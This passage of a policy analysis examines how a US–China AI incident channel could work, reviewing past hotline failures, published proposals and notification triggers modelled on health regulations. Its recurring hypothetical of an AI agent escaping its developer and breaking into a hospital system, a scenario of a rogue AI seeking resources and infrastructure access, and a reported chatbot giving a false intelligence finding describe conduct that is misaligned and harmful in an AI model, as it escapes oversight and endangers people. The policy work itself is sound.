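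According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the presidents did not speak until 14 May, when Clinton apologised again and promised an investigation. Jiang said he had already received Clinton's letter. By then Chinese officials had insisted for a week that the bombing was deliberate. The episode closely resembles the hospital case, because Washington was reporting an accident to a government that did not believe it.

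The second crisis began on 1 April 2001, when a US Navy EP-3 reconnaissance plane collided with a Chinese fighter over the South China Sea. The US plane landed on China's Hainan island, where the PLA held its 24 crew members for 11 days. Freeman and McFarland say that the foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer a call from the US ambassador, Joseph Prueher. Pacific Forum puts the silence at 24 hours and quotes John Keefe, who worked at the embassy, calling it "the day of phone calls not returned". Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, remembered more than 12 hours of silence. According to Geographical's retelling of her account, she found that her Chinese counterpart was visiting Argentina and had the Argentines take him a phone at a barbecue.

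These figures may all be right, since different people were calling different offices. The Americans went through the embassy and personal contacts. None of the detailed accounts involves the presidential hotline, and Pacific Forum says it was not used. Karson and Koh's statement that calls on the hotline went unanswered in 2001 is therefore also doubtful.

In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Accounts disagree about whether China had suspended the Defense Telephone Link. The Ukrainian outlet UA.News, summarizing a South China Morning Post report in *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, says that Beijing suspended "the hotline" that month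 and agreed in November 2023 to restore it. Karson and Koh say that China cancelled several other military talks but never formally suspended the link.

The balloon crisis six months later supports Karson and Koh. On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Within hours Austin tried to reach Defence Minister Wei Fenghe on what Setopati, a Nepali news site, calls a special crisis line. Freeman and McFarland identify it as the Defense Telephone Link. Wei declined the call. Some days later the Chinese ministry explained that the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for dialogue. If the line had been suspended, the ministry could have given that as a simpler explanation.

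Austin's call is the clearest case of a Chinese official refusing to talk on a line the two governments had built for emergencies. In the other three crises, Chinese officials were reluctant to talk at all, whichever phone line the Americans used. Usually somebody was there to answer but had decided not to talk or was waiting for permission. Kurt Campbell, President Joe Biden's Indo-Pacific coordinator, described the problem differently, saying that hotlines tend to "ring endlessly in empty rooms", according to Pacific Forum.

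### Why Chinese officials stayed silent

#### Seatbelts for speeders

Freeman and McFarland take their title from a Chinese objection to crisis lines in general. The objection is that American commanders may send more ships and aircraft close to China's coast if they expect to smooth over any collision with a phone call, just as a driver who wears a seatbelt may feel safe enough to speed. On this view, an unreliable hotline gives Washington a reason to keep its distance.

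Swaine found a related disagreement in years of unofficial talks with Chinese experts. American officials mostly want tools to stop a crisis from getting worse. Chinese officials want to discuss its causes, by which they mean American military activity near China and support for Taiwan. Washington resists because the talks would then be about its own policies. Kan reports that Randy Schriver, a former State Department official, made a similar point in 2009, saying he thought China cared more about stopping American reconnaissance than about the maritime agreement it had signed.

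The seatbelt argument explains why the hotline negotiations took so long better than it explains why Jiang did not come to the phone after the embassy bombing in Belgrade. Taking the call would not have made Washington more likely to bomb another embassy.

If the argument also holds for an AI channel, Beijing would suspect American companies of using notices as a licence for reckless tests. In the hospital case, Chinese officials might demand that the company stop testing such agents, and refuse to discuss passwords and server addresses until it did. However, the two countries are more alike in AI than in reconnaissance. American planes patrol near China's coast far more than Chinese planes patrol near America's, but companies in both countries build powerful models, and a Chinese agent could just as easily break into an American hospital. Beijing may want a channel if Chinese companies are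 taking similar risks.

Freeman and McFarland also describe a less defensive motive. Chinese strategists have written about crises as opportunities to show resolve and gain bargaining power, which a quick explanation by phone would waste. After the Hainan collision, Jiang demanded an apology and compensation. If an AI incident broke a hospital system in China, the government might make similar demands, and it would weaken them by immediately accepting that nobody in Washington was to blame.

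#### Waiting for the leadership

Another explanation is that Chinese officials cannot speak to foreigners until the top leaders have agreed on a response. Freeman and McFarland describe a system that passes orders down more easily than it passes information up. Officials who talk to the Americans on their own initiative risk being accused of acting under foreign influence, so they stay silent while the leaders consult, which can take days. American officials have more freedom to decide on the spot.

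A lack of instructions may well explain why calls went unanswered in the first hours after the Hainan collision, but it doesn't explain the balloon case, where the defence minister turned down the call the same day. A refusal that quick was a decision, and someone above him had probably approved it.

If this explanation is right, an AI notice would reach the Chinese end, but officials there would be slow to respond, whether or not they were angry and even if the notice was useful to them. Procedure could help with part of the problem. Freeman and McFarland cite a proposal by Christian Ruhl, a researcher on global risks, for a text line on which staff could confirm receipt of a message without formally replying. A duty officer could do that without political instructions, but would need them before telling the hospitals to change their passwords on American advice, unless the leadership had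 approved that step in advance.

#### Silence as a political signal

Beijing also cuts off contact to show displeasure. Its defence ministry came close to saying so in 2023 with its remark about the proper atmosphere. Kan found that the PLA suspended military exchanges after Washington announced arms sales to Taiwan in October 2008 and again in January 2010. The Pentagon called this "continued politicization". After Pelosi's visit, high-level military contact resumed only once Biden and President Xi Jinping had met near San Francisco in November 2023. The Arms Control Association's *China, U.S. Restore Military Communications* quotes a Chinese spokesman who described the first video call, in December, as a way to carry out what the two leaders had agreed.

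This explanation has the most direct evidence behind it. It also predicts the worst failure for an AI channel, because the cause of the silence may be unrelated to AI. China could leave a notice about a runaway AI agent unanswered because of a US arms sale to Taiwan days earlier, even if both governments considered the agent dangerous.

Karson and Koh would put an AI channel in civilian agencies, partly because they expect military contacts to be disrupted first in a dispute. China's 2022 cancellations partly support this, since they included several military talks. But the line that went unused in 1999 connected the two presidents, and the ministry that kept the ambassador waiting in 2001 was civilian. Moving the channel out of the defence ministries would make unanswered messages less likely but would not rule them out.

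#### The wrong offices

The existing lines may also connect people who can't settle the matter. Swaine argues that the agreements on ships and aircraft cover the conduct of crews but leave out the national leaders who would have to end a serious crisis. Leaders, in turn, may not know what their own forces are doing. When Gates visited Beijing in January 2011, the PLA tested a new stealth fighter, and he later said that President Hu Jintao seemed surprised to be asked about it.

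An AI incident would make the mismatch worse. A president is unlikely to know what an agent at a private company did overnight, and a general might be unable to judge whether the company's explanation was plausible. Karson and Koh criticise the presidential and defence lines on these grounds, since neither has specialists who could describe an AI failure or assess how serious it is. If they are right, a notice would go unanswered, or receive a useless answer, because nobody at the receiving desk understood it. This is probably the easiest cause to fix, since each government can choose whom to put at the desk. But it explains little of the earlier record, since Wei Fenghe could have discussed the balloon without a specialist.

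### Calls and talks that did work

The hotlines have also worked at times. In May 2008 Admiral Timothy Keating, who led American forces in the Pacific, made the first operational call on the Defense Telephone Link. He told a senior PLA general about two American transport planes bringing relief supplies to earthquake victims in Sichuan. In the autumn of 2020 Chinese leaders feared that President Donald Trump would attack China before the US election, and Milley used the link to assure his counterpart that no such plan existed. Freeman and McFarland partly credit unofficial contacts, who had told the Pentagon how worried the Chinese side was.

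In both successful calls, the caller had something Beijing wanted to hear. Keating offered aid, and Milley had information about a possible attack that China could not easily have got elsewhere. But after Belgrade and the balloon, the Americans were mainly offering their own account of something they had already done, and Chinese leaders lost little by making them wait. Two calls are thin evidence, but they suggest that the content of a notice affects the chance of a response. Even an angry government would have reason to read a message explaining how to lock an AI agent out of a hospital's servers, though it could more easily ignore one that only denied blame.

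The maritime talks show that contact can recover. China suspended them in August 2022, and UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027* reports that they resumed in April 2024 and have taken place twice a year since. In 2026 officers met in Hawaii in May and in Shanghai in November, according to Global Times. The Shanghai meeting began two days after Washington tightened restrictions on access to advanced chips, so Beijing does not suspend talks over every dispute. Still, the suspension lasted about 20 months. A gap like that would do more harm to an incident channel than to regular meetings, which can be rescheduled, because a hospital cannot use a warning that arrives after the attack.

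China and Russia also agreed in 2009 that each must notify the other before launching ballistic missiles, and in 2020 they extended the agreement for ten years. Beijing therefore has no objection in principle to written notification, even about weapons it prefers to keep secret. The agreement is weaker evidence of how China would report accidents, because a planned launch involves no embarrassment or dispute over blame. China's relationship with Russia is also much warmer than its relationship with the United States. Its notification agreement with Washington, a 2014 memorandum on major military activities, does not bind either side.

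The most recent counter-evidence is the memorandum on military crisis communication that the two governments promised alongside the AI agreement in September 2026. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) called the Chinese statement "light on details", but quoted Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the emphasis on military dialogue as an attempt to make the relationship more durably stable.

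Beijing appears to want the memorandum more than Washington does, which does not fit the familiar picture of Americans pressing for a hotline and Chinese officials putting them off. According to Kommersant's *SCMP*, a Russian summary of South China Morning Post reporting, the Chinese side proposed the memorandum and is keen to finish it. The Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagree about how much it should cover.

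The working group on crisis communications is modest. Cynthia Carras, a Pentagon official responsible for China policy, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei, the deputy head of a PLA bureau, led its November meeting, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). They discussed additional channels for managing a crisis. The Pentagon calls the meetings annual, but Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026) describes this one as the fourth, although the group dates from 2019 or 2020. Analysts cited by Kommersant doubt that officials at this level could handle a crisis over Taiwan or nuclear weapons.

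Freeman and McFarland, writing before the September summit, warned that China has often negotiated new lines to repair relations after a period of tension, then left them unused in the next crisis. The AI agreement also followed a period of tension, coming less than three weeks after American agencies accused Chinese firms of copying American models. China's eagerness to sign the military memorandum is therefore weak evidence that its officials would answer a call. A binding duty to respond within hours would be stronger evidence, because the 2015 rules for the telephone link are voluntary and allow a full day to decline.

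## The published proposals for an AI incident channel

Researchers were publishing designs for an AI incident channel two years before the governments agreed to build one. The designs range from a hotline between leaders to a short list of contacts at a few agencies. American researchers have supplied most of the technical detail, while Chinese authors have written more about the terms of use, such as who decides whether an incident is serious and what happens to a government that stays silent.

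### Ruhl's hotline

A few weeks after the Geneva talks, Christian Ruhl of Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, wrote *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024). He argued for copying the direct link of 1963 and the accidents agreement of 1971. His hotline would cover both civilian and military AI. The governments could build a new line or agree to discuss AI incidents on the lines they already have.

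They would also sign an "AI Incidents Measures Agreement", a counterpart to the 1971 text. Ruhl suggests that it could require advance notice of major training runs, the long computations that produce a new model, and of new military systems that use AI. He points out that a 2023 executive order, which Trump has since revoked, required American companies to report large training runs to the US government. This precedent gives his proposal little support, because a company willing to tell its own government when its next model is coming may well refuse to tell a foreign rival.

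Ruhl gives two scenarios. In the first, an American drone loses contact with the rest of its swarm over the South China Sea, and the US military wants to tell the PLA that the drone's actions are unintended. In the second, China learns that an AI system built in a third country is accumulating resources on the stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. China calls the United States, and the two governments may have only minutes to act.

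A short message might be enough for the drone, provided the PLA believes it. The second case is less embarrassing because neither government built the system, but it requires far more technical work. Even if the presidents agreed by telephone to cooperate, their engineers would still have to find the system and cut it off. This case also falls outside Bessent's November wording, which covers only a nation's own models. His September proposal may have been broader. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*, drawing on a Reuters report, said it could include warnings about rogue AI anywhere in the world.

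Ruhl acknowledges that China has ignored crisis lines before, including during the balloon incident. He takes this as a reason to push harder, so that the two countries get into the habit of calling each other, as Washington and Moscow did after the Cuban Missile Crisis. But that crisis had badly frightened the Americans and Soviets, and the United States and China have had no comparable scare over AI.

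Ruhl is more persuasive when he argues that such an agreement is politically possible. A US advisory body, the National Security Commission on AI, suggested rules for autonomous systems based on the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea, and Zhou Bo, a PLA senior colonel, has also cited that agreement as a model. A study by the Center for a New American Security developed the commission's idea further. Ruhl discloses that the study received money from the fund he manages.

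### Karson and Koh's technical line

The most detailed proposal for a line between specialists came from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, after the Beijing summit of May 2026. Karson Elmgren and Koh, who call their recommendations provisional, propose a dedicated channel for urgent notices, run by civilian agencies and limited to technical facts. Elmgren, who signed the proposal as "Karson", also worked on two of the proposals below.

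Karson and Koh define an AI incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires "an urgent large-scale response". This excludes slow problems, such as a model gradually losing accuracy. Three tiers would govern when and how officials use the channel. Karson and Koh don't spell out the tiers, but they draw on distinctions made by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, between sharing information, reporting an incident and responding to one.

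The State Department and China's foreign ministry could host the channel, each with a technical partner. The American partner would be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models for the US government, and the Chinese one would be the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main AI regulator. Staff would exchange routine messages between emergencies to keep the channel working.

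The channel would be voluntary. Karson and Koh expect American critics to worry that Beijing will demand concessions for taking part, as it has with earlier arrangements. They answer that neither side can use the channel as leverage if both are equally afraid of AI accidents, and they see signs of that fear in both countries. Anthropic's limited release of its Mythos model seems to have led the Trump administration to take the risks more seriously. In China, Xi has warned of "technological loss of control", and the 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. Shared fear is a good reason to set up a channel, but it does less to prevent either side from suspending it over Taiwan.

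Karson and Koh also bar attribution, the judgement of who caused an incident and whether they meant to. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* gives a good reason for this caution. In 2015 Xi and Obama promised not to support hacking to steal trade secrets for the purpose of helping their companies compete. The promise soon failed, and ChinaTalk notes that "neither side trusts the other as arbiter of 'intent'".

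However, a strict ban would prevent Washington from sending the most important message in the hospital case. Telling Beijing that the agent was American and had escaped by accident is a statement about both cause and intent. A workable version would let a government explain its own part in an incident but keep accusations for other channels. Karson and Koh say that cases of clear hostility by a state belong elsewhere, but on the first day the Chinese engineers can't tell whether theirs is such a case.

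### Standing talks

Other researchers would start with regular meetings. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, another IAPS proposal, give the dialogue four tasks:

- agreeing on definitions and categories for AI risks and incidents
- routinely sharing information about risks, incidents and domestic rules
- setting up procedures for notifying each other of incidents
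- consulting after an incident and reviewing what happened

Godek and Elmgren propose a coordinating group led by appointed representatives, with subgroups for particular subjects. The subgroups would include technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry, and would cover military and civilian matters. The proposal would introduce all this in phases.

Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, which they take as evidence that the United States and China can sustain a narrow dialogue if meetings are regular and both sides find them useful. The evidence is mixed, because the talks were suspended for a long time after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan but later resumed.

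The dialogue would be most useful before and after an emergency. In the hospital case, officials would already have agreed on a form and on whether a runaway agent counts as an incident. Once the booking system was working again, Chinese specialists could ask how the agent had escaped and compare the answers with the first American notice. This check on the notice's honesty would come late, but the US government would know when it wrote the notice that it would face these questions.

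Officials could build on existing unofficial work on definitions. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in the Tsinghua University essay collection *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理*, report that the university's Center for International Security and Strategy has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security with Brookings since 2019. Each side has published three reports on AI terminology. Such work can't commit a government, and Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, argued in Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that nothing can replace direct official contact.

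The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, has made the broadest case for talking early. In a September commentary, Steve Kelly and colleagues argued that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking" before the first AI crisis. Kelly had made a related argument in May, after visiting Shanghai and Beijing with Elmgren and Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) calls for a structured dialogue on loss of control.

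On that trip Kelly, a retired FBI agent who twice served on the National Security Council staff, presented a method that IST had adapted from intelligence work. Analysts list the signs that would precede a crisis, then watch for them. If the two governments shared even part of such a list, they could warn each other about a near miss before any damage occurred. The three authors argue for talks and leave the design of a line, including its host, trigger and deadline, to others.

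The best evidence that a habit of talking helps is Milley's reassurance to Beijing in 2020, which unofficial contacts helped to prompt. The balloon crisis is evidence against this, because China's defence minister declined Austin's call even though Biden and Xi had met in Bali less than three months earlier.

### Chinese proposals

Among the Chinese authors, Xiao Qian, the deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, has the clearest plan. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, would begin with emergency contact points at the relevant agencies and let them develop into a more formal crisis channel. She wants the two sides to be able to communicate about five kinds of event:

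- major AI safety incidents
- unexpected behaviour by the most advanced models
- significant cyber events involving AI
- large AI failures that affect critical infrastructure
- vulnerabilities in AI systems

A joint technical working group would also meet regularly to exchange information on testing, incident reporting and the classification of risks. Her colleague Sun Chenghao asked for much the same in September.

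Xiao's plan would cost less than creating a new institution, and the two governments could probably take its first step within weeks. But she does not name the agencies, and words like "major" and "significant" leave each government to decide what to report. She also thinks the talks would go better if neither side imposed new sanctions or technology restrictions just beforehand. But Washington tightened its chip restrictions before the Shenzhen meeting.

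Some Chinese commentators want firmer rules. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November US–China AI dialogue will discuss"), from Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, cites someone involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side, who said that time had been short in September and that the governments would take up specifics in November. The commentary suggests that the two sides first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They should then settle which events to report, how quickly and with what information, and what should happen when a government fails to report.

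Yuyuan Tantian differs from the American authors in suggesting consequences for silence. Karson and Koh want no enforceable commitments, and R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* welcomes crisis channels but warns against letting the talks drift towards enforceable limits on AI. R Street mainly worries about limits on what American companies may build, which a duty to report accidents would not impose.

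A more practical objection is that a government can be punished for failing to report an incident only if somebody discovers it, and accidents inside a data centre would mostly stay hidden. Yuyuan Tantian also does not explain what the consequences would be or who would impose them.

Another Chinese concern is that Washington will define the terms alone. 虎嗅网's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) ("What exactly did China and the US discuss on AI?"), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, says the two sides mainly disagree about who decides that an incident seriously threatens national security. It says Beijing insists on reciprocity and does not want either side to set the threshold on its own. It adds that China has not clearly named an office to receive the calls.

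Economic officials are handling the work for now. *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("The US–China AI dialogue takes the stage"), a report in Taiwan's United Daily News (聯合新聞網), said that the two sides had set the next session for 27 November and were preparing it within their trade consultations. This is convenient because Bessent and He Lifeng already meet there, but it also puts AI accidents on the same schedule as trade issues such as tariffs and soybeans.

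### The proposals side by side

"Open" marks a point that the proposal does not settle.

| | Ruhl | Karson and Koh | Godek and Elmgren | Kelly, Beall and Elmgren | Xiao | Yuyuan Tantian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Hotline, new or existing, with a written agreement | Dedicated technical line | Standing dialogue that sets up notification | Structured dialogue | Contact points and a working group | Notification rules agreed in the official dialogue |
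| Hosts | Open | State Department with CAISI; foreign ministry with CAC, as one option | Appointed representatives, with lead agencies for the subgroups | Open | "Relevant agencies", unnamed | Open |
| Staff | Leaders; others open | Diplomats and AI specialists | Technical officials, cybersecurity specialists, industry | Open | Technical experts in the working group; contact points open | Open |
| Scope | Civilian and military AI | Accidents, misuse, theft and loss of control; no clearly hostile state acts | Civilian and military AI | Loss of control | Five kinds of event | Loss of control and escapes |
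| Trigger | Open | Danger to life or property that needs an urgent large-scale response | For the dialogue to define | Open | "Major" or "significant" events, undefined | For the governments to agree, with risk grades |
| Speed | Minutes in the worst case; no deadline | Faster than existing lines; no deadline | For the dialogue to settle | Open | Open | A deadline, for the governments to agree |
| Meetings | Open | Routine exchanges; interval open | Regular | Open | Regular working group | November 2026 session; later rhythm open |
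| Safeguard against misuse | Open | Technical facts only; no attribution or intelligence exchange | Review after an incident | Open | Open | Consequences for not reporting |

The last row has little in it, and its safeguards mostly address different abuses. Limiting notices to technical facts makes it harder to fish for secrets, while a later review might expose a lie. Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the channel's durability would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) proposes that the US government work with AI companies to avoid revealing too much. That proposal concerns talks on testing models, for which officials have weeks to prepare, whereas an official with a live incident might have an hour to decide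 what to leave out.

### A new line or an existing one

The case for using an existing line is that it costs little and already works. In 2013, Obama and Putin routed cyber inquiries through the existing Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. The United States and China have no such centre between them, but they could add AI to the presidential link or the Defense Telephone Link.

Karson and Koh argue that these lines fall short in speed, expertise, procedures and political resilience. They overstate the problem of speed, because the defence link has an exception for crises. Political resilience is no better an argument for a new line, because an angry government could ignore it as easily as the existing ones.

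Karson and Koh are right about expertise and procedures, but a new office and a new form would solve both problems, whichever channel carried the message. Their own plan partly reuses existing institutions, because they chose the State Department for its experience running the American end of the link with Moscow.

Defenders of the existing lines can reply that a channel for rare emergencies will decay from disuse. Karson and Koh propose keeping it in use with routine traffic, but they don't say what that traffic would be. Xiao's list suggests that it could include notices of vulnerabilities in AI systems, which engineers find far more often than AI agents break into hospital systems. Both governments would withhold some vulnerabilities that their own hackers might want to use, but even a few notices a month would show whether the line worked.

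The case for a new office with its own form is therefore stronger, as long as the presidential link remains available if the office does not answer.

### Leaders or technical staff first

The best reason to contact national leaders first is that only they can call off a retaliation. Ruhl wants leaders to be able to manage an incident within minutes. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that communication should reach both leaders quickly if an incident affected nuclear command and control or similarly critical infrastructure. Another reason to start with leaders is that lower-level officials in the Chinese system may wait for instructions from the top before acting on a message.

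On the other hand, a president who took the call about the hospital could do little with it. The useful information would be a list of stolen passwords and the addresses of the servers the agent was using, which someone would have to pass to an engineer before it could help anyone. A call between leaders also takes time to arrange, can easily turn to other subjects, and leaves more room to bargain than a form that specialists fill in. Singer recalls that at Geneva in 2024, the Chinese officials were keen to get export controls lifted.

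Specialists may understand the notice but be unable to act on it, a problem Xiao calls the "expertise-authority gap". Most knowledge about advanced AI is in companies and universities, while governments have the power to handle a crisis. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds a similar split in both countries between the people who know how to test models and the people with political authority. An engineer in Beijing might recognise at once that the American advice was sound but still need a minister's permission to send it to the hospital.

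Karson and Koh partly address this by choosing the CAC, which has technical staff and is close to the political leadership. They hope it could pass a notice to specialists without sending it up the political chain first. That would work only if the leaders had already given permission. Before any incident, each government could authorise its technical office to confirm receipt, ask questions and pass on defensive advice, and could list the cases in which the office must wake a senior official, including Sisson's nuclear example.

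With those permissions in place, technical staff should make contact first in nearly every case. The exception is when one side may already be treating the incident as an attack. The leaders then need to hear within minutes that it may be an accident, even if nobody can yet explain how it happened.

### Military incidents in or out

The most dangerous misunderstandings are military. Huxiu retells a CNN report of 18 September about an American intelligence analyst who used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East in the spring of 2026, during the conflict with Iran. The chatbot reported that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it unreliable. CNN had four sources. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry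 said it was not aware of the matter.

Huxiu suggests that the near miss led to the agreement on a channel, because the New York talks came two days after CNN's story. Neither government has made that connection, and the dates alone prove little. It is also unclear whether a channel would have prevented the boarding, because the Americans believed the report and did not know there was an accident to announce. They could have asked Beijing about the cargo, but they would hardly have trusted the answer. An analyst averted the boarding by checking the work. A channel would have become useful an hour later if American troops had boarded the Chinese ship and Washington had needed to explain why.

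Still, such cases show why Ruhl includes military AI, and the early American proposal seems to have included it too. According to Tom's Hardware, each side might tell the other when one of its autonomous systems had done something that could look like an attack, a description that fits a stray drone at least as well as a runaway AI agent.

The case for excluding military incidents is that including them could disrupt reporting of civilian ones. Armed forces are secretive about their systems, and Beijing has often suspended military contacts before others. If one channel covered both, a dispute over an arms sale could hold up notice of a civilian incident, such as the failure of a hospital booking system. Chinese scholars have also been cautious about discussing military AI. CSIS's *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue*, a translation of an article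 by Tsinghua researchers, describes some agreement on basic principles for AI in defence, but the researchers expected more from talks on other matters, such as crime and terrorism.

Godek and Elmgren propose a compromise in which the existing defence lines would handle military AI in the physical world, such as drones and ships, while the dialogue's subgroups would still include people from the military side. This fits the separate September undertakings on AI and on military crises.

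The compromise does not make clear which line to use when an incident is digital and nobody knows who is behind it. Chinese officials would face this problem in the hospital case. If each office could refuse a notice as the other's responsibility, the notice would go back and forth while the damage spread. Both offices should therefore have to accept any notice about an AI system, confirm receipt and forward it if necessary. The defence ministries could still handle incidents involving their drones, and a civilian office could take the first report of an intrusion without establishing who was responsible.

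## Which incidents should trigger a notice

The offices at each end would still need a rule for when to send a notice. If the threshold is too low, companies' everyday mishaps will fill the channel until staff stop reading closely, and a rival will learn a little more about unreleased models from each notice. If it is too high, the first notice will arrive after the damage, when the other government may already believe it is under attack.

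Public health officials also have to decide which signs of a disease outbreak are serious. According to PAHO (2023), the regional office for the Americas of the World Health Organization (WHO), in an average month the WHO's analysts pick up about 1,000 relevant signals, which lead to 35 new events and only 5 rapid risk assessments. The WHO can sift these signals as an outsider, but under an AI channel the government that had the accident would do the sifting, and it would often have reasons to find nothing worth reporting.

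### Four kinds of trigger

The simplest trigger is harm. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, spent more than 18 months on definitions built around it, according to OECD's *Name it to tame it*. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, define an AI incident as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to one of these harms:

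- injury or damage to people's health
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event, including a near miss, that "could plausibly lead to" an incident. A serious AI incident involves a death, serious harm to health, property, communities or the environment, a serious violation of rights, or a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. A serious incident is an AI disaster if it also disrupts a whole community or society and may exceed that group's ability to cope.

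These definitions suit a database better than an alert line. Under them, a company that infringes copyright by training a model on someone's books has caused an AI incident, but that doesn't call for an urgent notice to Beijing. The serious category, however, is too narrow. In the hospital case, the failure might not qualify unless patients came to serious harm, because engineers could eventually restore the booking system and the disruption would not be irreversible. Perset and Aranda also leave each jurisdiction to decide what is serious. Karson and Koh suggest drawing on the OECD's reporting framework for a standard notification form. That is a better use of the OECD's work than deciding which incidents trigger a notice, although China is not a member and may not want to adopt its vocabulary unchanged.

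A trigger could instead depend on whether the effects cross a border, as in the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. This would exclude domestic failures, and the affected country could often confirm the effects itself. But a Chinese company may keep its data on a server in Singapore, so officials would have to decide whether to go by the server's location or its owner's country. The condition would also exclude a dangerous AI agent that is still inside a laboratory.

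Officials could also base the trigger on what the system did, for example whether an agent entered a computer without authorisation or got around the controls meant to confine it. Company staff can often determine this from their logs before anyone has estimated the damage. But such a notice reveals the abilities of a model the other side may never have heard of.

The last kind of trigger is the risk that the other government will mistake an accident for an attack. This trigger is the closest to the channel's purpose, and it would cover even an incident that did no damage. It also requires officials to guess how a rival will interpret an incident, often before they understand it themselves.

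Three analysts who spoke to VOA suggested different triggers. Paul Triolo thought a likely trigger was an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to concentrate on incidents that do serious physical or economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital's computers and forcing the hospital to close. Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI.

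Triolo's trigger is the easiest to apply quickly, but it would produce far more notices than Chan's. Sisson's categories are useful for deciding what the channel is for, but less useful as a trigger, because an official who sees an intrusion may not know for days which category it belongs to. Triolo added that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and could then agree on a threshold for notifying each other.

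### The four questions of the health regulations

The International Health Regulations, which bind 196 countries, combine several kinds of trigger in one procedure. Each country has a national focal point, an office that the WHO can reach at any time. It works roughly as follows:

1. Officials assess every urgent report within 48 hours.
2. If they confirm a case of smallpox, polio, SARS or a new subtype of human influenza, the country must notify the WHO whatever the circumstances.
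3. For other events they answer the four questions in Annex 2 of the regulations: whether the effect on public health is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether it has a significant chance of spreading to other countries, and whether it could well lead to limits on travel or trade.
4. If the answer to at least two questions is yes, the country must notify the WHO within 24 hours of the assessment.

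The questions and the two-yes rule come from Annex 2 as *Global Public Health Security* describes it. The fixed list in step 2 saves officials from arguing about the most dangerous diseases, and the questions can cover a disease that nobody has named yet. The rule also covers chemical and radioactive events.

Under the WHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)*, a country with too little information to answer the questions should still keep the WHO informed and consult it. A country that finds evidence of a risk outside its own territory should report it within 24 hours, as far as practicable. If the WHO hears of an outbreak from someone else, it can ask the country concerned, which must reply or at least acknowledge the request within 24 hours. According to the UK Government's *International Health Regulations 2005*, the British focal point may also contact the WHO informally about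 events below the threshold, but a health ministry official must approve this first.

*Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues, 2012) tested the four questions on 175 past disease events. An investigator answered them using only what people knew at the time, and three experts later judged which events had been of international concern. The questions flagged 44 of the 46 events that were, but also 80 of the 129 that were not, so nearly two in three notices would have been unnecessary.

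According to the study, this is a good trade-off for diseases, because a missed epidemic does far more harm than an unnecessary notice. It is less favourable for AI, where an unnecessary notice might expose a secret. The weakest questions were about whether an event was serious or unusual. The investigator's answer on seriousness agreed with the experts' view only about half the time, compared with 81 per cent for international spread. An AI trigger should therefore rely on seriousness as little as possible, although both Bessent's November wording and Chan's suggestion depend on it.

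### Why countries still report late

A good rule does not ensure that governments report on time. Anema, Druyts and colleagues surveyed 133 national focal points for *Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations* (2012). Most thought 24 hours was a reasonable deadline, but 40 per cent needed clearance from two or three people or offices before notifying. Almost a third worried that early contact with a neighbour would needlessly alarm its government. According to WHO's *Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations (2005)*, the researchers concluded that the obstacles were probably poor surveillance, slow internal communication and fear of trade and travel restrictions within countries, rather than the four questions used to decide whether to notify.

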